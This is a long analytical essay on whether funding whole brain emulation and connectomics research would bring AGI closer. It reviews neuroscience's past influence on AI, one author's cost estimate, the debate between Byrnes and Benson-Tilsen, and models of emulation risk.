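The artificial neuron is the clearest case of an AI advance that came from biology. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 used such neurons to recognise patterns. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) starts its history with the perceptron. According to *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, four features of deep learning came from biology: units that pass on signals, roughly all-or-none responses, many layers,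 and connection strengths that change with learning.

Developers change those strengths using backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each connection contributed to it. This method did not come from biology, and *The brain as a blueprint* describes such methods as biologically implausible. Neuroscience therefore did contribute to AI, but its contribution was a very general idea that did not require brain scans to discover.

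Neuroscience made a more specific contribution to convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years. Such a network looks for the same small pattern, such as an edge, at every position in an image. Kunihiko Fukushima designed an ancestor of these networks in 1980, based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from single cells in the visual cortex. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical version to read handwritten digits.

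Gershman went back to the original recordings and found that they contradict the main assumption of convolutional networks, which is that the units in a layer are shifted copies of one another. Hubel and Wiesel's cells varied in shape, and they responded to patches of the visual field from 4 to 10 degrees across, a wide range given that the sharpest part of human vision covers about one degree. Engineers took a rough idea from biology, and the part they got wrong made the networks practical. If every unit is a copy, one small set of numbers can serve the whole image, and the network has far less to learn.

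Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) is a method for predicting reward. A program keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come. After each step it compares the old estimate V(t) with the reward r that has just arrived plus the new estimate V(t+1), which a factor γ slightly discounts because it concerns the future:

error = r + γV(t+1) − V(t)

The program then adjusts the old estimate to reduce the error, so it can learn from a game that is starting to go badly before the game ends.

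Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed this theory, knew the psychology of animal learning well, but Gershman doubts that it gave them the algorithm. Their 1981 paper and their 1990 chapter on conditioning draw on largely the same animal experiments, but only the chapter uses TD learning. Between the two, Sutton had worked out the structure of the engineering problem. This supports Gershman's view but doesn't settle it, since data can take years to inspire an idea. Any inspiration, though, came from watching how animals behave, which doesn't require a connectome.

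In 1997, nearly a decade after Sutton published the TD learning algorithm, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected the activity of dopamine neurons with the error in its formula. Their discovery came too late to shape the algorithm. The Transmitter reports that a large body of evidence supports the connection, but that Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2022, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it. TD learning works in machines whichever account is right.

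Attention has the name that most suggests a link to the brain, though its actual link is perhaps the weakest. Earlier translation programs compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-size list of numbers before translating it, which lost detail. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the program refer back to the original sentence as it translated. For each new word, the program divides a fixed total weight among the original words, usually putting most of it on one or two.

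In recollections published by the newsletter Turing Post, Bahdanau mentions English exercises at school in which his gaze moved back and forth between two texts. He denies any influence from cognitive science papers and thinks the idea was inevitable once hardware was fast enough. He named the system RNNSearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last drafts. Bengio told the newsletter that he knew of earlier work in neuroscience, but that his own insight came from thinking about how people translate. Turing Post concludes that cognitive science and neuroscience inspired the mechanism, which goes further than either man's account. Jürgen Schmidhuber had published a closely related mechanism in the early 1990s, apparently without influencing the 2014 work.

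Attention in machines is best described as a parallel to attention in brains. *Understanding Attention* (Sawant and Singh, 2020) found that many of the ideas do not overlap significantly between fields, although all concern the control of limited resources. *Rethinking Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that attention in both selectively routes information but is implemented differently. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, made attention its central operation. Even Zador, in a 2024 interview with The Transmitter, called transformers almost a counterexample to the successes of brain-inspired AI.

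Experience replay, which dates from 1992, probably also arose independently of brain research. A program stores records of what has happened to it and later trains on them again, much as a resting brain reactivates recent memories. But engineers had an obvious reason to do this anyway, because experience gained by trial and error is hard to collect and wasteful to use only once.

### Why data alone rarely yields an algorithm

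Gershman thinks the pattern has a general explanation, which is that researchers have to know what kind of structure to look for before they can see the principle at work in recordings of neurons. Neuroscientists have usually got that knowledge from outside biology. Information theory gave them models of efficient coding in the senses, statistical mechanics gave them models of memory, and statistical decision theory gave them models of how the brain weighs evidence.

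Gershman accepts that biological inspiration for AI has to be loose, since nobody could copy every detail of a brain into a machine. But somebody still has to choose which details to copy, and he thinks this is impossible without starting from a computational theory.

Gershman proposes a more modest role for neuroscience, which he calls convergence. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the engineers have some reason to think they are on the right track. This could still speed up AI a little, by helping developers choose between candidates that perform about equally well on existing tests. Gershman also allows that neuroscience could discover something new. Sophisticated models of early visual areas predict neural activity only slightly better than an untrained model does, so those areas may use computational tricks that nobody has noticed.

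AI developers may be most likely to borrow from brain research to reduce energy use, since chips that imitate the brain's noisy, intermittent signalling need much less power. So far, developers have mostly preferred more convenient methods that use more electricity. When Harvard founded an institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested limiting its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the directors did not follow his advice.

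Gershman's argument is reassuring about brain scans and recordings, because an AI company could not extract an algorithm from them if nobody knew what to look for. It is less reassuring about working brain models, which a company could train and enlarge without understanding them. Past research provides little evidence about that possibility, since neuroscientists have never had such a model to share.

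### What has crossed over recently

AI researchers now draw fewer ideas from neuroscience than they once did. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025), which argues for reversing this decline, attributes it to a race to build larger systems with more computing power and more data from the internet. The paper proposes adding three features of mammalian brains to current models: actions, a hierarchy of parts that can combine in new ways, and memory for particular episodes.

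Other surveys also describe much of the benefit as still to come. *Bridging Brains and Machines* suggests that further features of the brain may help AI learn more efficiently and understand physical objects intuitively. *The brain as a blueprint* covers brain-inspired methods that already work in deep learning, but says recent discoveries about how neurons learn could help later. It also notes that the precise rule behind plasticity is still unknown, so the rule's absence from today's AI is weak evidence that it would be useless there.

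Machine learning has helped neuroscience in some of the best-known work on fly brains. Benson-Tilsen discusses two examples from 2024 in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. Lappalainen and colleagues set the parameters of their fly model by training it to perform a task, while Cowley and colleagues trained theirs on functional behaviour. Both studies use training to fill gaps in the data, which is the shortcut Benson-Tilsen fears, but they do not show that an AI company would gain anything from the result. Better evidence of a benefit to AI would be a component derived from brain data that outperformed an ordinary network using the same amount of computation.

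### An estimate in days

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, an author who writes as djbinder estimates how much sooner AGI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research beforehand. The calculation, which djbinder made with help from the AI model Claude, multiplies two numbers:

speed-up in years = F₁ × F₂

F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience. F₂ is $100 million divided by a year's worldwide spending on the neuroscience most relevant to computation. If AGI is T years away, neuroscience as a whole brings it forward by F₁ × T years, and $100 million pays for F₂ / T of the neuroscience done in that time. Multiplying the two cancels T, so $100 million brings AGI forward by F₁ × F₂ years.

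To estimate F₁, djbinder sorts twenty major deep learning innovations by how much neuroscience influenced them. Neuroscience strongly influenced two, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network. It weakly influenced five: TD learning, recurrent networks, experience replay, attention and ReLU, a simple rule for how strongly an artificial neuron responds. These have some connection to neuroscience, but engineers or mathematicians could plausibly have developed them without it. Neuroscience had no meaningful influence on the other thirteen, which include backpropagation, transformers and learning from human feedback.

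djbinder uses this list to derive neuroscience's share, which is 20% over the whole history of AI, about 5% over the past fifteen years and almost nothing over the past five. The first two figures fit the list if a weak influence counts for about a third of a strong one. Counting every innovation equally is questionable, since most of the others would be pointless without neural networks. But neuroscience contributed neural networks decades ago, and a funder needs to know what it will add next.

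djbinder also checks the estimate against spending. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and by djbinder's figures $2–4 billion on relevant neuroscience, or about 2% as much. If neuroscience contributed far more than 2% of AI progress, AI companies would be making a large mistake by not funding more of it. They may well neglect speculative research that takes decades to produce returns, but djbinder doubts that this could explain so large a mistake. The memo's central value for F₁ is 3%, although djbinder thinks the most likely value is zero.

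For F₂, djbinder puts the relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion a year, so that $100 million buys between 5% and 10% of it.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (F₁) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million buys (F₂) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

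The memo labels the last row as days "per year of AI timeline", but the timeline cancels out, so the figures are total speed-ups. The spending figures are also uncertain. djbinder uses $2–4 billion in one step and $1–2 billion in the other for much the same research, while Schons's estimate for basic neuroscience comes to $0.8 billion a year. The central speed-up rises to 1.4 days with Schons's figure and falls to about 0.4 days with $3 billion, so it stays at around a day in either case.

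The memo also covers the case of a single large discovery instead of steady contributions. AI companies might run into a limit, and neuroscientists might be the first, or the only, people to find the idea that gets past it. djbinder assumes that such a discovery has a 20% chance of happening per decade and would bring progress forward by five years. The expected gain is one year per decade, or 10%, which equals the high value for F₁.

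djbinder considers these numbers generous, and they do require AI companies to hit a wall of which there is little sign in late 2026. Some researchers would still take the possibility seriously. Adam Marblestone, who once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that the brain's advantage lies in its reward functions rather than its architecture.

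### Why a small average does not settle the matter

Benson-Tilsen could accept nearly all of this, since he thinks brain research has contributed little to AI so far because neuroscientists have achieved so little. He also thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce partial emulations soon. He is warning about an emulation project that comes close to succeeding. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, likewise expects that a serious attempt at emulation would reveal the brain's learning algorithms before it succeeded.

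Benson-Tilsen's version depends partly on how he defines emulation research. He includes anything that helps to reproduce in a computer the "algorithmic structure of the brain that produces intelligence in humans", so anyone who makes progress by this measure has, almost by definition, learned something about intelligence. A team that builds faster microscopes may make very little progress of this kind, even if it hopes to upload people eventually.

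djbinder's estimate, by contrast, averages over everything that might come of $100 million, and most of the possibilities are uneventful. The model of a single discovery shows how much an average can hide. A 20% chance per decade is about 2% a year, and $100 million buys about 7% of a year's research, so the money has roughly a one-in-700 chance of producing the discovery. Multiplied by five years, this gives an expected speed-up of two and a half days. Those two and a half days stand for a very small chance of losing five years.

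The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation is no more likely to lead to the missing idea than a dollar spent on any other relevant neuroscience. This could be badly wrong for a programme that concentrates on plasticity. If the missing idea is a learning rule, and only a tenth of current spending has any chance of leading to it, the same $100 million would buy about 70% of a year's useful research. The chance of a discovery would rise to about one in 70, and the expected speed-up to nearly four weeks. Averages from past neuroscience are an even poorer guide to a programme large enough to have a serious chance of emulating a human, since no such programme has existed.

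If $100 million adds little risk because it is a comparatively small sum, it also does little to bring a human emulation closer. The break-even point for a programme that might stall depends only on the ratio between the chance of stalling at a dangerous point and the chance of full success, so it stays the same if both are a thousand times smaller. djbinder's estimate therefore cannot show whether emulation research does more good than harm through its effect on AI. It is more useful to donors who want the research for other reasons. Someone hoping for better psychiatric treatments can weigh them against an expected AI speed-up of about a day, and many would accept that trade-off.

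## Whether some emulation research is safe to fund

A donor who worries about partial emulations might still want to fund emulation research that avoids producing them. Supporters have proposed keeping the project secret, copying a brain without working out how it thinks, using machine learning where data are missing, and leaving out everything slower than electrical signalling. Benson-Tilsen expects each of these plans either to fail or to produce the dangerous knowledge anyway. He is much less certain about funding only maps of the brain's wiring. Steven Byrnes, the critic who told Benson-Tilsen that a large enough gain in alignment could justify some speeding-up of AGI, researches the safety of brain-like AI and is enthusiastic about such maps.

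### Keeping the project secret

If partial emulations are dangerous only because AI companies would use them, a project could avoid the harm by publishing nothing until it had emulated a whole person. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but finds it somewhat implausible that anyone could keep the work secret. A true emulation would be by far the most complex thing people had ever built, and the work would take many years. Staff would change jobs and take their knowledge with them. Even if they revealed no technical details, outsiders might learn that a method worked and so know which approach to pursue.

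The project would also be hard to hide. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) discusses a plan by a researcher who writes as davidad. He estimates that it would take about 600,000 microscopes to image one human brain in ten years, after swelling it for light microscopy. He imagines an international consortium with 10 to 100 sites.

A project could respond by keeping only the dangerous part secret. Scanning needs enormous facilities but reveals little about how brains learn, while a fairly small team could work on the functional model in secret. Byrnes sketches a similar plan in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. If complete human connectomes already existed when researchers came to understand the brain's algorithms, emulation might arrive at almost the same time as brain-like AI. With very good secrecy and some luck, the project might then have emulations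 for a while before brain-like AI existed. Byrnes later estimated that this period would last a couple of years at most.

Keeping a secret for two years is much easier than keeping one for twenty, so this improves on the original plan. But the team would be hiding its most valuable knowledge when rivals were probably close to finding it. Byrnes also gives several reasons why the last step could take years. The scan might lack some essential data. Computer chips might run the brain's algorithms best in a form very different from the biological one, so engineers would have to translate a person's memories into a new format, perhaps with losses. An AI company would have neither problem, since it could use artificial parts for whatever was missing and would have no memories to preserve.

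### Copying without understanding

Byrnes wishes that researchers could copy a brain without understanding it. He imagines an unreadable computer file that perfectly simulates one clever, kind adult and stops working if anybody alters it. Many fast copies of this person could take their time over building safe AGI. But if researchers understood the program, somebody could give a copy ten times as many cortical neurons and replace its natural drives with a desire to maximise a share price.

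The economist Robin Hanson has given the main argument that such a copy is possible. Brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from its other processes. Engineers have already used this isolation to make artificial ears and eyes. If it holds throughout the brain, researchers only need to learn how each kind of cell turns inputs into outputs, and then connect the cells as the scan shows.

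This approach has worked for a computer chip. *6502 simulated mind uploading for microprocessors* describes how a group photographed the 6502, the processor in the Apple II, through a microscope and simulated it transistor by transistor. Their copy ran real Atari games. People who understood the chip's design wrote the earlier software versions, but this group needed to understand only transistors. Understanding a chip may even be harder than copying it. Neuroscientists who tried their standard methods on a microprocessor, including destroying individual transistors to see what happened, did not gain a meaningful understanding of it.

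Byrnes pointed out that running Pong by simulating its transistors is hopelessly slow, and he draws the opposite lesson from chips. To get a copy fast enough to use, somebody has to work out the chip's logic. Brains also lack standard parts. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes suggests that the brain may contain about as many peculiar kinds of component as it has functional circuits. If so, studying the components one by one would save little work compared with working out the circuits.

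Several of his examples concern processes that a short recording of a single cell would miss:

- When young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus release pulses of oxytocin in unison every few minutes. Once researchers had posed the right questions, it took them another twenty years to explain how, although they knew what they were trying to explain and could reach the cells unusually easily.
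- Animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if they feel sick within minutes. In the neurons that seem to be responsible, a new taste sets off two chemical processes, which wind down after about three and eight hours.
- Many receptors start a chain of reactions inside the cell that can alter almost anything about it, including how it learns, over almost any length of time.

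When a copy built from such parts behaves wrongly, a researcher who doesn't know what each part does can't tell which omission matters. Byrnes cites a lobster circuit of about thirty neurons that biologists still can't fully explain, though they have known its wiring for years. He concludes that people will have to understand the brain before they can emulate it. Benson-Tilsen agrees, and notes that people who tell him emulation is easier than he thinks usually propose a shortcut that departs from pure copying.

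Hanson could reply that better instruments will eventually solve these difficulties, and he may be right. But he allows up to a thousand years for biologists to understand signalling in brain cells, which is too long for anyone trying to influence the arrival of AGI. The file's safety is also doubtful. A commenter asked Byrnes what would happen if a company bought an emulation and tried to improve it without understanding it. Random changes would probably break it, but AI developers already use training to improve programs they don't understand, and nobody knows whether training would break an emulation too.

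### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Researchers could also use training to fill in whatever they cannot measure, the shortcut Benson-Tilsen fears. People trust the idea of emulation largely because a copied person should have a person's values, and each part that engineers train instead of copying weakens that reason.

Some enthusiasts aim to replace most of the detailed neuroscience with training. A commenter on Byrnes's eight examples had joined a workshop group on this approach, which the group called "lo-fi uploading". Researchers would fill a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors, build a realistic simulation of it, and train a neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. This might produce an excellent imitation of a mouse, but it would be an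 emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense only if it also reproduced the causes of the behaviour, which the training does not guarantee.

A less extreme idea is to train a large model to predict the activity of human neurons, much as language models learn to predict words. In the discussion of davidad's plan, Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried that the result could be powerful without being aligned. Training might produce a model that matched human inputs and outputs but worked differently, and behaved unpredictably in new situations. Davidad shared the worry, though he thought neural activity would be somewhat better to imitate than words because it reveals more about how a person produces them. Sandberg was more hopeful. He suggested that actually having many human qualities may be the simplest way for a system to imitate them, and that researchers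 could check whether an emulation's responses had the same causes as a living brain's.

The best answer to Benson-Tilsen is probably to restrict what the training may optimise. A network that learns to predict a synapse's strength from its size is not rewarded for making the emulation clever. Zanichelli and colleagues favour this sort of training. Benson-Tilsen replies that the experiment they mainly rely on, which linked synapse size to strength, recovers only one electrical property. Changes in a neuron's shape and gene activity over minutes to days would be much harder to infer. This is a serious limitation, because researchers with good data on fast signalling and almost none on learning would be most tempted to train for performance on learning, the part that matters most to AI companies.

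Davidad suggests using organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown in a laboratory, to catch such substitutions early. Researchers could record a living organoid, slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. The method is promising for electrical activity, but an organoid has no behaviour or childhood memories to test. Sandberg fears that teams would keep adjusting their models until a close fit to the data hid a faulty explanation. The McGovern Institute reports that scientists have no consensus on what makes an emulation good enough.

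The virtual fly of March 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. Its walking skills came from trained controllers, not from the copied brain. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* nevertheless quotes Eon's cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it "a copy of a biological brain" making a body move. This is harmless in a fly, but with a human emulation, somebody would have to know exactly which parts of the character came from the person and which from the training.

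### Leaving out the slow processes

A project could also avoid discovering the brain's learning rule by building a frozen emulation, which has no long-term plasticity. Davidad lays out the usual argument that fast electrical activity is enough. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond more quickly still. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the gap at a synapse but not much further, so any other signal must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in tissue occur only across membranes. A model of the membranes and synapses should therefore capture the computation behind fast thought, and researchers could ignore slower machinery such as gene regulation.

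Even this reduced model would require more than a wiring map. Davidad expects dozens of kinds of membrane protein to matter, and gives a 70% chance that the need to measure them will be an obstacle. He gives a 30% chance that glia, the brain's other main type of cell, will also be an obstacle.

Benson-Tilsen objected at the time that most of what people care about takes more than five minutes, not three seconds, and that thinking for that long may require lasting changes in the brain. Davidad does not claim otherwise, and says that an emulation made by any process he knows of probably could not learn or form memories.

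The participants compared such an emulation to the patient known as H.M. As National Geographic (2014) recounts, a surgeon treated H.M.'s seizures in 1953 by removing parts of his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. H.M. never again formed a lasting memory of an event, but his intelligence remained normal. The comparison makes a frozen emulation sound more capable than it would be, because H.M. could still learn new motor tasks, whereas a frozen emulation would have no lasting plasticity of any kind.

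It is less clear whether a person can do difficult intellectual work without plasticity. One commenter imagined copying an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist just before the exam, and guessed that the frozen copy would do about as well as the original. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the important learning in the preceding weeks and months. On this view, a frozen copy of a great physicist would know a lot of string theory but could never write another groundbreaking paper.

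Both commenters in that 2023 exchange used GPT-4 as the comparison. AI systems have since become far better at mathematics, so a frozen mathematician would now add much less. The remaining argument for such copies is that people could trust them, and that enough working together might achieve what a single one could not.

### How long a copy would have to last

A commenter with the same hope proposed to Benson-Tilsen that many time-limited snapshots of a person could check one another's work. Benson-Tilsen replied that people who last thirty seconds cannot tell good work from bad, so they would have to let some very bad work through or reject nearly everything, and the project would get nowhere.

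The obstacle is smaller, but remains, when copies last for hours. Benson-Tilsen thinks that an organisation whose members each last ten hours might need 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing power as one whose members could continue working. Suppose a copy spends eight hours reading about a problem and has two hours left to think. Operators could save the copy's state after the eighth hour and start every later copy from there, so that the reading need not be repeated. Each copy would still have only two hours to contribute, and would then have to explain its progress to somebody else.

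This trick also needs a copy that can remember what it reads over eight hours. A frozen emulation could presumably do this only by keeping written notes and rereading them. An emulation that lasts a working day would therefore need at least some of the plasticity that freezing was meant to avoid. Benson-Tilsen thinks that an emulation lasting six months would be about as hard to make as one that stayed human almost indefinitely.

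The choice of people would matter too. He expects a hundred well-chosen experts, each lasting a week, to achieve far more than a hundred times what one such expert could with a hundred times the parallel computing power, because managers could send each problem to the right person. Real people could coordinate the work and retain an overall understanding of it. To find out how much a project loses through repeated handovers, he suggests asking scientists about their past discoveries. For a discovery that took six months, they would be asked whether colleagues who took over after three months, with the best possible notes, could have finished it in another four and a half.

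The commenter also thought that random noise in every neuron of an imperfect copy might average out, but that subtly false memories could do serious damage. Benson-Tilsen expects whole kinds of brain activity to be missing or distorted. The copy might fail to form certain concepts, or not dread things it should. Such defects would undermine the trust the plan depends on, and the copies checking the work might not notice them, since they could have the same defects.

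### Byrnes's two systems

Byrnes's main reason for funding connectomics depends on his theory that the brain has two subsystems, and is unrelated to emulation. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* describes a Learning Subsystem that makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and learns from scratch during life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and the mechanisms behind human social instincts.

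The steering system supplies the reward signals that train the learning system. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which endorses the theory, explains that a learning machine can learn almost anything and the steering system determines what it has to learn. By analogy, a designer of brain-like AI would need both a learning algorithm and a reward function, which scores how well the AI is doing.

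Byrnes thinks it matters greatly whether researchers first understand the brain's learning system or its steering system. If they understand the learning system first, developers may be able to build AGI but have no idea how to make it compassionate. He would like researchers to understand the steering system a very long time before the learning system, because people would then at least know how evolution made humans care about one another, and may be able to adapt the method. But he says almost all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning system, and they mostly ask how rewards change it, not how the brain computes the rewards.

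The theory also explains why he expects alignment to need deliberate funding. Anyone who builds AGI needs a sufficiently good learning algorithm, so somebody will find one before AGI arrives whether or not safety researchers help. But developers can build AGI without a reward function that makes an AI kind, so people may never find one unless they make an effort to look for it.

### What a wiring map would add

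Byrnes sees little extra danger in a complete map of a mouse brain. In machine learning terms, a map of the cortex would give researchers a trained model's weights but not the procedure that produced them. Because he thinks the cortex is fairly uniform, he considers a complete map very unlikely to reveal anything about a small column of cortex that researchers haven't already measured more cheaply. For example, atlases of gene activity already cover every type of cell in the mouse cortex.

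The steering system consists of many specialised circuits, and a discovery about one may reveal little about another. Byrnes estimates that it has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, with functions such as tracking loneliness. Graduate students in a few laboratories carefully characterise about ten of them a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Researchers know a lot about the circuits for hunger because they are interested in obesity, but few have had a comparable reason to study the circuits for compassion.

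Connectomics would help researchers choose which groups of cells to study first, by showing where each group receives its inputs and sends its outputs. It would not replace this work, because a map does not show which cells make an animal kind. Byrnes expects researchers to need theories and further experiments to find them. The cost may be manageable. According to IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, an essay that proposes mapping the reward circuits of mammals, new technology is pushing the price of a mouse connectome from billions of dollars to tens of millions.

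The result is less certain to help anyone align an AI. Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, in which case a mouse map would be a poor guide to them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* doubts that emulations would reveal much about human values that researchers could not learn more cheaply from people and language models. Byrnes could answer that he wants to know how the brain produces values, and that interviews reveal only the values themselves. That seems right, but an explanation of how hormones and hypothalamic cells make a mouse care for its young might still leave researchers far from a usable reward function.

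The choice of technique also matters. A commenter recalled that the most promising methods for imaging the brain in fine detail reach only its outer millimetres or centimetres. Such methods would be better suited to the cortex, which Byrnes wants researchers to understand later, than to the deep structures he wants them to study now. Another commenter replied that ultrasound can already image blood vessels throughout the head and may eventually image single neurons. Mapping dead tissue avoids this depth limit because technicians can slice through the whole brain.

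### Benson-Tilsen's replies

Benson-Tilsen believes "a little bit" that connectomics could do more good than harm. He says he knows enough to be confident that a wiring map alone would not amount to an emulation, but not enough to judge whether it would help AI companies. Human cortex may differ enough from mouse cortex to suggest new ideas. The map may also allow someone to make an inaccurate emulation that becomes capable after training.

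He is more definite about publication. He thinks publishing a map is bad if it significantly helps others build a partial emulation, and he expects that it probably would help them that much. A team studying the map for clues about kindness could not stop others from using it to model and enlarge the mouse's cortex.

Fruit fly research partly supports him. When the first complete adult fly connectome appeared in 2023, a software engineer from the laboratory that led the work told Byrnes that other researchers were already using it to simulate the whole brain, with some initial success. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to enable sophisticated simulations and predictive models of neural circuits, which would make it easier to get from map to model. But the fly models had little or no plasticity. They are evidence that a public map encourages others to build partial emulations, but not that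 these emulations contain anything an AI company would want.

Benson-Tilsen also replies that he has learned from past failures not to trust funders with such trade-offs. Byrnes answers that rejecting a proposal because earlier ones went badly is like ignoring every warning of catastrophe because earlier warnings proved false. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is fairly rational to ignore such warnings by default, unless the argument for one is sufficiently convincing. He would likewise give past failures substantial weight even after studying a particular proposal.

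Byrnes unintentionally provides some of the best evidence for this caution. He says nearly everyone he can think of who is doing the most dangerous kind of AI research describes it in terms that suggest safety, and that most of them are sincere. He expects them to fool their friends and government regulators as they have fooled themselves. A funder would have trouble telling these people from researchers with a sound plan. Even an honest description of a programme may not show whether it will help more with building AI or with steering it. Astera, which funds large-scale brain research, hopes, among other things, for new approaches to both "building and steering AI systems".

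Byrnes suggests that funders ask whether developers need a result to build AGI. If they do, somebody will probably discover it before AGI arrives, so learning it early mostly brings AGI nearer. If they don't need it, which Byrnes thinks is true of social drives, funding may produce knowledge the world would otherwise lack. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the applicant's good intentions. But it applies to a project's results, and a whole-brain map would also include the cortex. A cautious donor could pay for maps of only the hypothalamus and brainstem. This would preserve much of the benefit Byrnes wants and give a builder of partial emulations far less to work with.

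### Delaying AGI or solving alignment

Although they argued at length, Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen both think that an organisation trying to create true human emulations would probably produce dangerous capabilities first, and both would like the secrets of human learning to stay hidden for longer. Byrnes proposed that their real disagreement was about priorities. Someone who mainly wants to delay AGI can oppose nearly all research that might bring it closer, but someone who mainly wants to solve alignment has to accept small risks of speeding up AGI to learn anything. Both men want to delay AGI and to solve alignment, but Byrnes would give up more delay for the same progress on alignment.

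Connectomics may bring AGI forward only slightly. In the memo, djbinder's high estimate is that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by four days. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of delay reduces the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points. Losing four days would then add about 0.11 points of risk, and a mapping project with that effect would be worthwhile if it had more than about one chance in 900 of preventing extinction by solving alignment. If the project also had a 1% chance of bringing AGI forward by five years, the required chance would rise to about one in 160. Someone who believed either set of numbers could value delay very highly and still support the project if it had a reasonable chance of helping with alignment.

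Benson-Tilsen doubts that it does, and this disagreement may matter more than the one about delay. He said he would be unsure about the project even if he thought that alignment had a fair chance of success and that connectomics would noticeably improve that chance. He suspects that research on reward functions is safe largely because it avoids the central questions about intelligence, and that it will fail for the same reason. One such question is whether a mind will keep its values as it learns and changes itself. He thinks researchers cannot understand what values are without answering it.

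Byrnes considers this demand impossible to meet, and unnecessary. Every generation, he argues, hands the world to successors whose decisions it cannot foresee, and nobody faults it for failing to prove that its grandchildren's values will stay the same. He thinks that if people can give an AI a good disposition, they should not also expect to predict its decisions. Benson-Tilsen replies that people can trust their grandchildren because those grandchildren are human. An AI built from scratch would not inherit human values, so its designers would have to understand values well enough to create them.

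Brain maps could help with this problem only if social drives are compact enough to find and can work in an otherwise nonhuman mind. Nobody knows whether either is true. Byrnes wants researchers to start anyway, because he hopes for a rough human connectome by about 2040 or 2050, and scientists would then need years to interpret it. He thinks the data would be useful even in the future Benson-Tilsen prefers, in which AGI comes late and people with enhanced intelligence work on alignment, because those people would also need experimental results that take decades to collect.

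## The dangers of a finished emulation, and whether delay makes them worse

Benson-Tilsen would welcome a faithful human emulation if researchers could create one without doing harm along the way. But a finished emulation would still be dangerous, even if it were a perfect copy of a decent person. Its operator, or anyone who stole the file, could make thousands of copies, run them faster than real time, reset them to an earlier state or edit their brains. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether these dangers could become catastrophic and what policy could do about them. They concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, which is the main argument that delay is dangerous.

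### From one person to a population

The first digital mind may take decades to design, but copying it would take no longer than copying any other software. Salamon points out that there could soon be billions of copies if there is a hardware overhang, meaning that computing power has built up before the software that can use it exists. Faster hardware would add to the effect. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that even one uploaded brain could become "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers", and that humanity would be unlikely to keep up.

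The change could be abrupt even without an overhang. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes a debate in which Robin Hanson, who generally doubts sudden leaps in AI, agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that emulation has a sharp threshold. A copy with slightly wrong neurons may be too confused to employ, while a slightly better one could do almost any job the original person could. The first project to cross the threshold would then own something very valuable that a rival a few months behind could not match.

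### Which technology comes last

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger probably depended on the order in which researchers solved the problems leading up to emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, shows why the order matters. He generated 100,000 imaginary futures, drawing at random the dates on which a project could afford enough computing power, scan a whole human brain and turn the scan into a running model. Emulation arrives with the last of the three:

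T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

He also calculated how many emulations someone could run for a million dollars when the technology arrived. He thought emulations would begin to compete with human workers at about one per million dollars. The table gives two shares for each case because he ran the model on two sets of historical data about computing power.

| Last to arrive | Share of futures | Likely situation on arrival | Emulations per million dollars |
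|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 56% or 32% | Years of warning from emulated animals | One at most |
| Scanning | 8% or 17% | Many copies of the few people scanned | Typically under 1,000, occasionally billions |
| Neuroscience | 35% or 51% | A sudden breakthrough in a field that seemed stuck | Typically under 1,000, occasionally billions |

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers can already emulate small animals but have to wait for computers powerful enough to emulate a human. Early emulations would also use a lot of electricity. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation needs much more power than a living brain, and in some it needs more than the whole world generated when he wrote.

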